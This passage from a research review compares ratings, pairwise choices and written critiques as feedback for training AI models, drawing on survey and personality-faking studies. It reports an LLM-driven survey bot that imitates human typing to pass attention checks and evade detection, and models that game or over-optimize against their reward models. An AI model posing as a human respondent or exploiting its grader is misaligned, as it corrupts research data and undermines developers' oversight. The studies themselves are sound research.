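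Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, examined American political surveys and found that almost everyone answered the open questions. The few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular subject, not unable to answer such questions in general. People often worry that open questions measure how articulate respondents are instead of what they think. These results are somewhat reassuring about who responds, but they don't show that everyone explains their views equally well.

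A question's format can also change which groups seem to hold a view. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that the apparent relationship between people's answers and their education could depend on whether a question was open or closed, and on whether it asked people to agree or disagree with a statement or to choose between two positions. Combining several questions into one score didn't solve the problem.

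A critique of an AI's answer therefore isn't a complete list of what the rater values. Someone who complains about the bleach and says nothing about the four good steps may still want to keep them, so a training procedure that treats silence as indifference would get her preferences wrong. But raters given a menu of complaints such as "too long", "impolite" and "off topic" may never mention the bleach, even with a box for other comments. Pew describes combining the two formats by asking open questions in a pilot study and building the list from the most common answers. Developers could write rubrics the same way, though a rare and serious fault might still be left off.

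### Answers written by language models

*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports that, until recently, the best practice for telling people from bots was to ask respondents to justify their answers in their own words, because bots could easily pick an option but were expected to write poor explanations.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated survey respondent. It used OpenAI's o4-mini model, an invented age, income and level of education, and a record of its previous answers. It typed its replies one character at a time, with typos and corrections. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Its written answers varied with its invented background, and it usually declined tasks that few people could do, such as writing FORTRAN code.

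Closed questions did not protect against automated respondents either. Westwood analysed seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. He calculated that between 10 and 52 automated respondents, all favouring one candidate, could have changed who was ahead. They would first have had to get into the polls, but after that they would only have needed to pick a candidate.

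In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey, not that it can keep an account on a survey platform undetected. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. They also distinguish automated respondents from real people who use a language model to help write their answers.

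Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how often respondents on seven platforms failed tests designed to detect AI agents. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that few of these people failed but many AI agents did. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The rate was 6% on Prolific, which wasn't significantly different from the in-person rate, and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Some of the online respondents who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text.

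A separate study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found lower rates. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. Westwood objected that outside researchers couldn't check the results because they had no access to the tool.

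The most effective test in Zhang and colleagues' study examined how respondents typed in a text box, checking for unusually fast or regular typing, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting. On its own, it flagged none of the people tested in person and all of the commercial AI agents that had only simple instructions. The test would not have worked on a page of buttons, where respondents type nothing. Text feedback can therefore make some dishonest respondents easier to catch, even though it gives them more ways to answer.

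An agent whose designer knew all the tests evaded detection. Running it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would use it to make money. That cost is less likely to deter an attacker who wants to change the results and is willing to pay.

People who use AI to help with their writing are harder to count. Westwood cites research in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample in 2024 reported using AI to answer open questions. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some may have copied the question to give it to a chatbot, but people also copy text to translate it or save a draft. Zhang and colleagues caution that their tests may miss people who use AI only to improve their own answers.

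### Rating quality instead of reporting an attitude

People are the authority on their own attitudes, so researchers who survey them can check whether their answers are consistent but usually can't look up the right ones. Ratings of AI outputs often depend on facts. A rater who wrongly believes that bleach is safe for wool may consistently give high grades to advice to use it, and a longer scale would only record his mistake more precisely. Consistency is therefore weaker evidence of good feedback than of a well-measured attitude. But the developer can compare the rater's grades with a textile expert's, which isn't possible for most attitudes.

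The problem of scale habits applies more directly to AI training. Suppose a lenient rater gives the bleach answer a 4 and a strict one gives a sound answer a 3. A reward model trained on the raw grades would learn to score the bleach answer higher. The developer could subtract each rater's average grade, but this works only if the raters see a similar mix of good and bad answers. If one person chooses between the two answers instead, his strictness doesn't matter.

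AI-written feedback also has to be interpreted differently when the question is about quality. Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (2026) that an AI agent can fluently answer a survey about a shampoo without having used it. Such an answer gives no information about a customer's experience, but a language model can still correctly explain why bleach dissolves wool. If a user pastes in an AI-written critique, the developer may get a sound judgement of the facts without learning whether the advice worked on her jumper. If the chatbot being trained wrote the critique, its own mistakes may return to it as human feedback.

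## Personality-test experiments on whether restricted answers reduce faking

Many employers give job applicants personality tests, and applicants, unlike most survey respondents, have something to gain from lying. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tried to make such tests harder to fake, mainly by restricting the available answers. Their experiments are the closest evidence from people on how the form of an answer affects manipulation.

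### Two ways to ask about planning

Personality tests usually show one statement at a time. *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?* (Wetzel, Frick and Brown, 2020) gives the example "I plan ahead", which people rate on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An applicant for almost any job can see which answer makes the best impression.

A forced-choice test shows two or more statements together and asks which describes the person best. An applicant might have to choose between "I plan ahead" and "I make new colleagues feel welcome", which both sound good. Designers usually match the statements for desirability by asking a separate group to rate how good each one sounds, then putting statements with similar ratings together. If the match is close, neither answer is obviously more flattering, so the applicant has no obvious reason to lie.

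Researchers usually measure faking by score inflation, which is how much higher people score when they want to impress than when they answer honestly. They express it in standard deviations, so inflation of 0.5 would lift someone from the middle of the honest scores to above 69% of them.

### How much faking remains

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes settings with scores when a job was at stake or participants imagined that one was. Average inflation was only 0.06. Wetzel and colleagues note that inflation ranged from 0 to 0.23 across five broad traits, whereas an earlier review had found 0.11 to 0.45 for single-statement tests.

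Forced-choice tests were consistently harder to fake when designers had matched the statements for desirability and used scoring that allowed comparisons between people. Tests on which people pick the one statement most like them also resisted faking well. People inflated their scores more on traits that mattered to the job.

The 0.06 figure is probably too low. Much of the data came from a test for army selection. The supposedly honest group took it alongside real selection tests and didn't know it was only for research. If both groups were trying to impress, comparing them would reveal little faking.

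Averaging across traits also hides some faking. Choosing one statement means rejecting another, so a higher score on one trait tends to come with a lower score on another. In pooled data from real applicants, forced-choice scores rose by 0.35 for conscientiousness and fell by 0.21 for openness to experience. In six small experiments that tested the same people twice and used purely relative scoring, conscientiousness scores rose by 1.08.

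Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, made a fairer comparison by including only studies with equivalent tests in both formats. Inflation was 0.41 for forced choice and 0.75 for single statements. For traits desirable in the situation, it was 0.61 and 0.99. On this evidence, forced choice removes somewhat less than half of the inflation.

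### Faking moves to the traits that count

In *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021) varied both the test format and the reason to lie. They recruited 652 people online and measured 15 traits with either ratings of single statements or 100 forced-choice pairs. Each statement had a desirability score between 0 and 1, and the scores within a pair could differ by up to 0.20 in one forced-choice version and 0.10 in the other.

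About 290 participants took their test twice, once honestly and once as if they were the ideal employee. The rest took theirs once, with a chance of a $10 bonus if they had the traits employers want and a warning that false answers could disqualify them. The table shows how much scores were inflated relative to honest scores, and includes four of the 15 traits.

| | Ratings | Pairs matched within 0.20 | Pairs matched within 0.10 |
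|---|---|---|---|
| All traits, told to fake | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Drive, told to fake | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Cooperativeness, told to fake | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Assertiveness, told to fake | 0.74 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Sensitivity, told to fake | 0.52 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| All traits, offered a bonus | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

People who faked the ratings could claim every good quality at once. When they had to choose between the options in a pair, they favoured traits that an employer would obviously want, such as drive and cooperativeness, at the expense of sensitivity. Forced choice therefore prevented faking almost completely on some traits and only partly on others.

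The bonus led to little faking in any format, and the differences between formats were not significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what people can do when told to lie, but much weaker evidence of what they do when offered a small prize.

### Less inflated, but not clearly more accurate

Employers care more about whether scores still predict anything than about whether they are inflated. Huber and colleagues compared scores with reported conduct at work, educational results and a test of handling emotional situations. They averaged the correlations for the 23 combinations of trait and outcome that were most clearly related across the whole experiment. When people answered honestly, the average was 0.15 in every format. When they faked, it was 0.15 for ratings, 0.09 for the loosely matched pairs and 0.14 for the closely matched ones. The differences between formats were not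 significant, and there was no evidence that forced choice preserved more of the tests' predictive value.

Faked ratings predicted outcomes as well as honest ones, which is surprising because they correlated only 0.32 with the same people's honest scores. Huber and colleagues suggest that faking changed what the ratings measured. Someone who knows what an ideal employee looks like can fake well, and that knowledge may also help at work. When the researchers removed what the 15 scores had in common, the correlation with outcomes for faked ratings fell from 0.15 to 0.01, compared with 0.05 and 0.07 for the two sets of pairs. The faked ratings could still help pick out good employees, but they contained almost no information about any particular trait.

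Other studies disagree about whether forced-choice scores predict outcomes better than ratings when people fake. Wetzel and colleagues found that faking reduced average correlations with outcomes from about 0.2 to about 0.1 in both formats. But when Speer and colleagues pooled studies with equivalent tests, forced-choice scores predicted outcomes better under faking. I would give the pooled result more weight than any single experiment, although the advantage evidently doesn't appear with every test.

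Schulte, Kaup and colleagues (2024), in *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons*, question whether inflation is the right measure. They had 573 people take a test honestly and then as if they were applicants. People answered using either ratings or comparisons in which they could also show how strongly they preferred one statement. The comparisons reduced inflation, but faked scores were no closer to honest ones than with ratings, and under some conditions faked and honest scores were negatively correlated.

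If faking raised every applicant's score by the same amount, an employer would still rank them correctly. Faking matters when it changes which applicant or chatbot answer ranks highest, which may not be clear from the average increase in scores.

### The match matters more than the number of answers

Wetzel and colleagues directly tested whether matching statements for desirability reduces faking. They randomly assigned 1,867 people to rate single statements or to rank the statements in sets of three. In one ranking version, the designers had matched the statements in all 20 sets for desirability. In another, they had put a flattering statement into seven of the sets. Participants first answered honestly, then answered as if applying for a master's programme in psychology, with a description of the ideal candidate. Conscientiousness scores rose by 0.47 with the matched sets, 0.63 with the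 partly unmatched ones and 1.62 with ratings.

Huber and colleagues found no significant benefit from closer matching, but even their less closely matched pairs were fairly similar. Wetzel and colleagues compared matched sets with sets in which one statement clearly stood out.

In *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, Frick (2021) reanalysed the rankings one set at a time. Her model assumes that people are more likely to fake a set when fakers agree on the best order. By this measure, all seven altered sets were easier to fake than the originals. But fakers still favoured some orders in the original matched sets. Three statements can go in six orders, but in one set fakers avoided putting "I am often sad" first, which left four. In another they agreed that "I like to talk to strangers" should come first, which left two. Frick's estimates imply that a participant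 with an average inclination to fake had about an 83% chance of faking even the most resistant matched set. These participants were told to fake, so real applicants would probably fake less.

Matching statements by how appealing they are can also fail when the test-taker's goal changes. Frick describes an experiment in which people claimed to be more agreeable when applying for a job as a nurse than as a manager. Two statements that appeal equally to someone applying to be a manager may therefore give someone applying to be a nurse an obvious best answer.

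An experiment with language models helps to separate the effect of matching statements from the effect of the number of answers. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models 50 invented personalities and had them answer either honestly or to make the best impression. The models rated 60 statements individually on a seven-point scale, and also compared the same statements in 30 matched pairs on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate".

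Across nine models and five traits, all 45 possible shifts towards a better impression were significant with ratings, but only four were significant with matched pairs. Both formats had seven possible answers per question, so having fewer options per question can't explain the protection. But the paired test had half as many questions, which may partly explain why it was somewhat worse at recovering the assigned personalities.

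Schulte and colleagues found something similar in people. When participants could show how strongly they preferred one statement to another, the amount of faking followed the difference in desirability between the two almost perfectly. Conversely, allowing only yes or no as answers to a statement such as "I plan ahead" would leave the best lie as obvious as before.

### What a good match costs

Suppose one applicant scores 9 for organisation and 8 for friendliness, and another scores 3 and 2. Each applicant's choice between "I plan ahead" and "I make new colleagues feel welcome" depends on the difference between their two scores, which is 1 for both applicants. The employer can learn from pairs like this that both are slightly more organised than friendly, but not that the first scores much higher on both traits, however many pairs they answer.

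One remedy is to add pairs with an unflattering statement, such as "I plan ahead" and "I am cold towards colleagues". Friendlier people are less likely to choose the second statement, so the choice depends on the sum of the two trait scores, which is 17 for the first applicant and 5 for the second. The sum and the difference together give both scores. For the first applicant, organisation is (17 + 1)/2 = 9 and friendliness is (17 − 1)/2 = 8. But these pairs are easy to fake, because anyone who wants the job can see which statement to choose.

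This trade-off appears in real tests. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *It's All Relative*, examined 49 samples of people who had both forced-choice and single-statement scores. Tests with closely matched statements were more likely to give scores that were meaningful only relative to a person's other scores. More relative scores resisted inflation better but were worse measures of the intended traits. Statistical models that estimate absolute levels from people's choices reduced the problem, but didn't fully solve it unless some sets of statements were unmatched.

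*Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2023) reports simulations in which a long forced-choice test that mixed favourable and unfavourable statements gave the same information as ratings, including people's tendency to choose flattering answers. Bäckström and Björklund recommend rewriting statements in neutral language, which could help in either format.

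Graded answers can recover some of the lost information without using unmatched pairs. *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High* reports that when people could grade their preference between two statements, more response categories made the scores more reliable and almost fully comparable between people. Together with Okada and colleagues' results, this suggests that a test can let people express more and still be hard to fake, as long as its statements are well matched.

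### When the liar has only one goal

A choice between two chatbot answers resembles a forced-choice test, except that developers don't match the answers for how much they would appeal to a dishonest rater. So a rater who wants to promote a brand, for example, knows which one to choose.

Most people in the faking experiments wanted to look good on several traits at once, which is harder than raising only one. Wetzel and colleagues had experts work out the ideal answers for the psychology programme. Those answers would have raised conscientiousness by 3.06 with ratings but only 0.74 with matched sets. Forced choice therefore limited even people who studied the goal carefully, because the ideal candidate also had to be calm, sociable, curious and kind. Someone who wants to raise only one trait can choose it every time and ignore the others.

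The closest test of this is Cao (2016), *Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures*. Cao had 1,559 people fake a test of vocational interests with a target job in mind. They inflated their scores less with forced choice than with ratings on interests that didn't match the job, but not on the one that did. Faking also weakened the link between outcomes and how well people's interests fitted the job, and forced choice did nothing to prevent this.

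A developer could try to copy the matching by showing raters two answers that both mention the brand or both omit it. A rater who wanted to promote the brand could then do little to help it, and his choice might reflect his honest view of everything else. But the developer would have to know which feature he wanted to promote, just as a test designer has to know which job an applicant wants. Honest raters who dislike the brand mentions would also lose the chance to vote against them.

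## Training experiments with ratings, comparisons and written feedback

Richer feedback helps a developer only if the training procedure can use the extra detail. Researchers test this by training models on different kinds of feedback and comparing the results. The fairest experiments use the same prompts, answers and raters, and change only the form of the judgement. This is hard because richer feedback usually takes more work, and a rater who spends ten minutes on a critique may also have judged the answer more carefully than one who clicks a button.

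### Grades and choices for the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected grades from 1 to 7 and choices between pairs for the same answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. They converted each pair of grades into a choice (a 5 beats a 4, and two 5s are a tie) and compared it with the choice raters had made directly. The two differed in 58% of 500 comparisons by people and 59% of about 42,000 by GPT-3.5.

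These figures overstate the conflict, because they count someone as inconsistent if she gave both answers a 6 and later picked one of them, though she hasn't contradicted herself. People also disagree within a single format. When a fourth person compared the same answers as three others, she matched their majority only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie called by just one side counted as half a match. Still, the format seems to have had some effect, since in some cases people graded the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

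Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's grades and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of several Alpaca answers. When people judged the results by choosing between answers, the choice-trained model improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the grade-trained model by 5.3. When people graded the results, the choice-trained model produced an improvement of 4 points and the grade-trained model 5. An experiment can therefore favour a feedback format by measuring success in the same format. Many of the benchmarks in later studies are based on choosing the better of two answers, which may give training on choices an advantage.

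*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company Nvidia, made a more careful comparison. For most prompts, at least three annotators graded two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in writing. The strength of preference correlated closely (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness grades, perhaps partly because annotators gave both in one sitting. But when two answers had the same grade, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the choices recorded differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to show.

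The researchers trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Grades for helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Grades for all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Choices without their strength | 91.5 |
| Choices weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
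| Helpfulness grades, then weighted choices | 93.7 |
| Written reasons followed by a choice | 88.1 |
| The same kind of model, trained to give only the choice | 90.0 |

Any of these scores could shift by about half a point by chance, so grades and weighted choices are about equally good. A further adjustment brought the combined model's score to 94.1, but that model needed two kinds of judgement for every pair.

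Ignoring how strongly annotators preferred one answer lowered the score by 1.2 points. Developers often discard this information, as Anthropic did when it reduced an eight-point scale to a binary signal. Multiplying the usual loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference, recovered those points. If the reward model scores the wrong answer three points higher in a "much better" pair, the loss is 9.1 instead of 3.0. The annotators had already recorded the strength, so this gain took no extra effort from them. But the gain depends on the formula. A different one, which pushed the gap between scores to be at least as large as the stated strength, scored 91.5, the same as ignoring strength.

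The annotators' written reasons were the most expressive part of the data but also the least useful. A reward model trained to write out these reasons before choosing did worse than one trained only to choose.

### Turning comments into yes-or-no judgements

Comments may be more useful if the reward model doesn't have to imitate them. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to break people's comments into yes-or-no judgements on named principles. The critique of the wool answer might become "accuracy of information: no" and "conciseness: no". This keeps the two faults but loses the suggestion to use a dry cleaner and makes the faults look equally serious.

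The comments came from more than 7,000 people, who wrote 50 to 250 words about each answer. The AI model had to quote the passage that supported each judgement, and the researchers discarded judgements whose quotation didn't match the comment. Three volunteers then checked 126 of the remaining judgements, and their majority view matched the AI model's judgement in 88.9% of cases.

Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no judgements over grades because people differ on what separates a 3 from a 4. They argue that the disagreement is worse for narrow principles, where raters may agree that an answer is concise but not on whether it is "very concise". This fits the survey evidence that people's answering habits affect their responses more on longer scales. The researchers also dropped the 13.8% of judgements in which an answer only partly met a principle, because a word such as "slightly" could mean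 10% or 50%.

They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. A looser filter that kept 95,000 merged judgements gave worse results, as did a stricter one that kept 11,000. Requiring agreement between raters evidently helped more than the lost detail hurt, but it also removes valid points that only one rater notices. If only one of three raters mentions that bleach is unsafe for wool, the reward model is never trained on her warning.

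The trained reward model takes a prompt, an answer and a principle, and estimates the probability that the answer meets the principle. Its reward is log P(yes) − log P(no), so a 90% probability of "yes" gives 2.2 and 50% gives 0. The researchers compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on choices between the same answers, using two benchmarks that test whether a model can identify the better of two answers.

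| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on choices | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on yes or no for helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with accuracy only | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with one suited to each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Yes-or-no judgements of overall helpfulness were only slightly better than choices between two answers, so most of the gain comes from naming the principle. On JudgeBench, 5.4 of the 7.4 points gained depend on the developer telling the reward model at test time which principle to apply. A model trained only on choices cannot use that information. The raters behind the yes-or-no judgements had also written whole paragraphs, which takes far more effort than choosing.

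Wang and colleagues also used their method to train a chatbot, Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with their yes-or-no reward model and to 47.5 with one that had learned from choices. Some of this eight-point difference may come from reasoning instead of the feedback. In this test, the yes-or-no model wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, while the other gave a score immediately and was about a hundred times faster.

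### Learning from a second attempt

A yes-or-no judgement leaves out any advice about how to fix an answer. Song and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from text feedback, uses that advice by letting the model read a critique of its answer and try again. Training then makes the second answer more or less likely as a response to the original question without the critique, because users want a good answer the first time. To set the size of this change, they subtract the average score of the first answers from the second answer's score. Suppose the model tries a puzzle eight times and gets it right twice, then gets it right all eight times after reading the critiques. Each second answer gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so training strongly reinforces it. The usual approach would compare the second answers with each other, and since they are all correct, each would get 0 and the model would learn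 nothing from them.

The method also leaves out a correction. The model writes its second answers after reading a critique, so in theory each answer should be weighted by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio becomes extreme over a long answer. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the whole answer is about 28,000 times less likely. Song and colleagues found that leaving out the correction made training more stable and gave better results, though it introduced some bias.

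A second method trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, in addition to ordinary training on scores. The learner was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the critic was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. All results below are for first attempts, without a critique.

| Task | Scores only | Critiques shown, but trained on scores | Trained on second attempts | Trained to predict critiques |
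|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The third column is the more useful baseline, because those models also read critiques and made second attempts. This barely improved their first attempts, except on Binary Matrix. The gains from the new methods were very large on the other two puzzles and small on the maths problems. The model had trained on puzzles like those in the test, but its maths training problems came from a different collection than the test problems.

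The content of the critique also matters. When Song and colleagues replaced it with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct, training on second attempts worked less well. But the critic was almost thirty times the size of the learner and could pass on knowledge that the learner lacked. The baselines trained only on scores either had no critiques or saw them without being trained to absorb them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a lot from a better-informed critic's explanations, but it shows less about what a rater gains by explaining a judgement she would otherwise have given as a number.

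Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to imitating people, where quality is often a matter of opinion. The model practised tasks such as playing characters from novels and making the mistakes a pupil would make in maths, and an AI judge gave it scores and critiques. Training on both gave an average of 0.726 across ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for scores alone, although the model did slightly worse on two of them. On a test of social skills, the critiques also helped the model keep secrets, while models trained on scores alone got worse at this during training.

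### How long a reward model holds up

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still be prone to over-optimization in training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether written judgements delay over-optimization.

Ye and Benton were interested in tasks that only a few human experts can judge, but they used AI models as the experts. Claude Opus 4.1 judged thousand-word stories by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each time, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. Because the setup treats expert judgements as scarce, a copy of the small model did most of the grading. Ye and Benton trained the small model against this grader, paused to collect expert judgements of its latest work, updated the grader and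 continued.

As a benchmark, they also trained each writer directly on the expert's scores, which raised its average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured what share of this improvement the cheaper methods achieved. The table gives their results for stories. Some of the judgement counts are calculated from the savings they report.

| Method | Expert judgements | Share of improvement | Percentage points per 1,000 judgements |
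|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores used directly | About 150,000 | 100% | 0.7 |
| Cheap grader follows a rubric based on expert critiques | About 3,000 | 35% | 12 |
| Cheap grader trained on written judgements, smallest version | About 7,500 | 80% | 11 |
| Cheap grader trained on written judgements, largest version | About 50,000 | 100% | 2 |

Without feedback from the expert, the cheap grader achieved 8% on stories. For plans, training the grader on written judgements achieved the full improvement with a tenth of the judgements. Rubrics achieved about 35%, no better than the 39% the cheap grader achieved without them. Haiku was already a fairly good grader, and written advice in its prompt did not improve its grading.

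One experiment compared two graders trained on the same number of expert judgements of stories. The first learned to reproduce the whole written judgement, including the score, and the second learned to predict only the score. With the score-only grader, over-optimization began within 200 training steps of every update. The grader trained on full judgements was much more robust to this, even though it went 800 steps between updates.

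The expert's effort can't explain this difference, because the expert wrote a critique before every score in both cases. But the score-only grader gave a number immediately, while the other grader wrote out its reasoning first. Reasoning isn't enough by itself, since the untrained grader also reasoned in writing and the writer over-optimized against it within a few hundred steps. Reasoning might still explain part of the difference. Training a grader on scores alone and letting it reason before scoring would test this. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and they tried the score-only grader only on stories.

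They also found that graders trained with access to the expert's critiques but not its scores did as well as graders given both. The critiques evidently contained most of the useful information in the scores.

This looks inconsistent with Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where learning to write reasons made a reward model less accurate. The amount of data may be part of the explanation. In Ye and Benton's experiment, training on a small number of written judgements made the grader agree with the expert less, and it needed thousands to improve. *HelpSteer2-Preference* had fewer than 7,000 pairs, with reasons written by many people instead of one fairly consistent expert. It also used a different measure, a benchmark of existing answers, which doesn't show what happens when training leads a chatbot to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

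A chatbot that exploits its grader's mistakes is bending its own feedback, so in this respect the richer feedback was harder to manipulate.

### Marking phrases and asking for praise

Written feedback can also show which part of an answer is at fault. In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reasons about an answer, writes a critique and marks the good and bad phrases. A reward model learns to do the same. Training then gives +1 to every token in a good phrase, −1 to every token in a bad one and 0 to the rest. In the wool answer, only the words recommending bleach would lose points, whereas a single low score for the whole answer would also count against the four good steps.

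On four coding benchmarks, a model trained on phrases that GPT-4o marked after explaining its judgement solved an average of 66.1% of problems, compared with 62.5% for standard training with one score per answer. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, it scored 34.7, while standard training scored 32.4. When GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining its judgement, the results fell to 59.2% and 28.6, below those for standard training.

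In both versions, the chatbot received a +1, 0 or −1 for each token, so being able to mark particular words wasn't enough. GPT-4o may have marked phrases more accurately after thinking them through, or the reward model may have learned more from marks that came with reasons. If the first explanation is right, much of the gain came from the rater's effort. In a test on summaries, labelling about 70% of the tokens did much worse than labelling selected phrases, because many of the extra labels fell on words such as "the".

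Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model without scores. They put the feedback an answer received in front of the question and train the model to produce that answer. The model learns which answers tend to receive which comments. To get a good answer, the developer puts a favourable comment in front of a new question.

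In theory, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(its original probability) × (the chance that the rater would make that comment about it).

Suppose the original model recommends bleach 80% of the time and a dry cleaner 20% of the time. The rater would call the dry-cleaner answer "accurate and clear" 90% of the time and the bleach answer 10% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities for each answer gives 0.18 for the dry cleaner and 0.08 for bleach, so when the developer asks for an "accurate and clear" answer, the model recommends the dry cleaner 69% of the time (0.18 / 0.26).

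The method changes how the model behaves. On MATH500, the model solved 68.5% of the problems when the preceding comment was favourable and 17.1% when the comment called the answer incoherent and incomplete.

This experiment controls unusually well for the rater's effort, because one AI judge, GPT-5-nano, wrote the comments and gave the scores in the same reply. Training on comments gave an average of 38.7% on five maths benchmarks, almost the same as the 38.4% from training on scores. A maths answer is mostly right or wrong, so a score may already capture nearly everything that matters. The results hint at one advantage of comments. The model trained on them was just as accurate even though GPT-5-nano gave its answers lower scores, which suggests that the model trained on scores had partly learned to get higher scores without giving better answers.

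Honest comments also caused a problem by making the model's answers shorter and shorter. Some of the favourable comments praised answers for being concise, so the model wrote shorter ones, which earned more of the same praise. Luo and colleagues had to filter out comments about length.

### Learning from users' replies

All the raters so far were asked for feedback, but people also give it without being asked when they thank a chatbot, correct it or repeat a question. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains an AI agent on these replies while people use it.

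The system separates two signals in a reply to the agent. The evaluative signal is whether the reply suggests that the agent did well. The directive signal is what the agent should have done differently, as in "you should have checked the file first". "Thanks, looks good" has only an evaluative signal. To get the evaluative signal, an AI judge reads the reply several times and votes +1, 0 or −1 each time, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint. The system then checks how the hint would have changed the probability of each word in the agent's response, and trains the agent to make the same changes without the hint.

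The researchers compared the signals by having another language model simulate three users. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these preferences in their first message. The researchers counted how many sessions the agent needed before its first response suited the user in three consecutive sessions.

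| Signals used | One agent shared by all three users | A separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Both | About 10 sessions | 15 |
| Evaluative only | 14 | 21 |
| Directive only | 30 | 29 |

Training on the richer signal alone was the slowest, probably because many replies contain no correction to learn from. Adding it to the evaluative signal still helped, and this required nothing extra from users because both signals came from the same replies.

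The method also depends on choosing hints carefully. The system generates several candidate hints and keeps the one that best fits the words the agent was already likely to use, because a hint that changes too much at once makes training unstable. In a test with a larger model, using both signals took about 12 sessions with this selection. With hints chosen at random it took 16, which was no better than using the evaluative signal alone.

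These preferences were very simple. The researchers counted grading as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long, and comments as friendly if they included phrases such as "well done!". Real users may want something that is harder to infer from a few replies, or may be inconsistent about what they want.

### Who did the extra work

The table compares the main result of each study with its closest control. The last column gives the most likely source of the gain.

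| Study | Feedback | Rater | Result | Control | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Choices instead of grades | GPT-3.5 | 11.2 points against 5.3 when people judged by choosing, 4 against 5 when they graded | Grades of the same answers | Unclear, as it depends on the measure |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Choices with strength | Paid annotators | 92.7 against 91.5 | The same choices without strength | Format |
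| *RLBFF* | Yes or no on principles taken from comments | Human annotators | 83.6 against 78.5 on RM-Bench | Choices between the same answers | Format, rater effort and the developer's choice of principle |
| Song and colleagues | Critiques | A much larger AI model | 80.2% against 35.2% on logic puzzles | Critiques shown, but training on scores | Format and the critic's knowledge |
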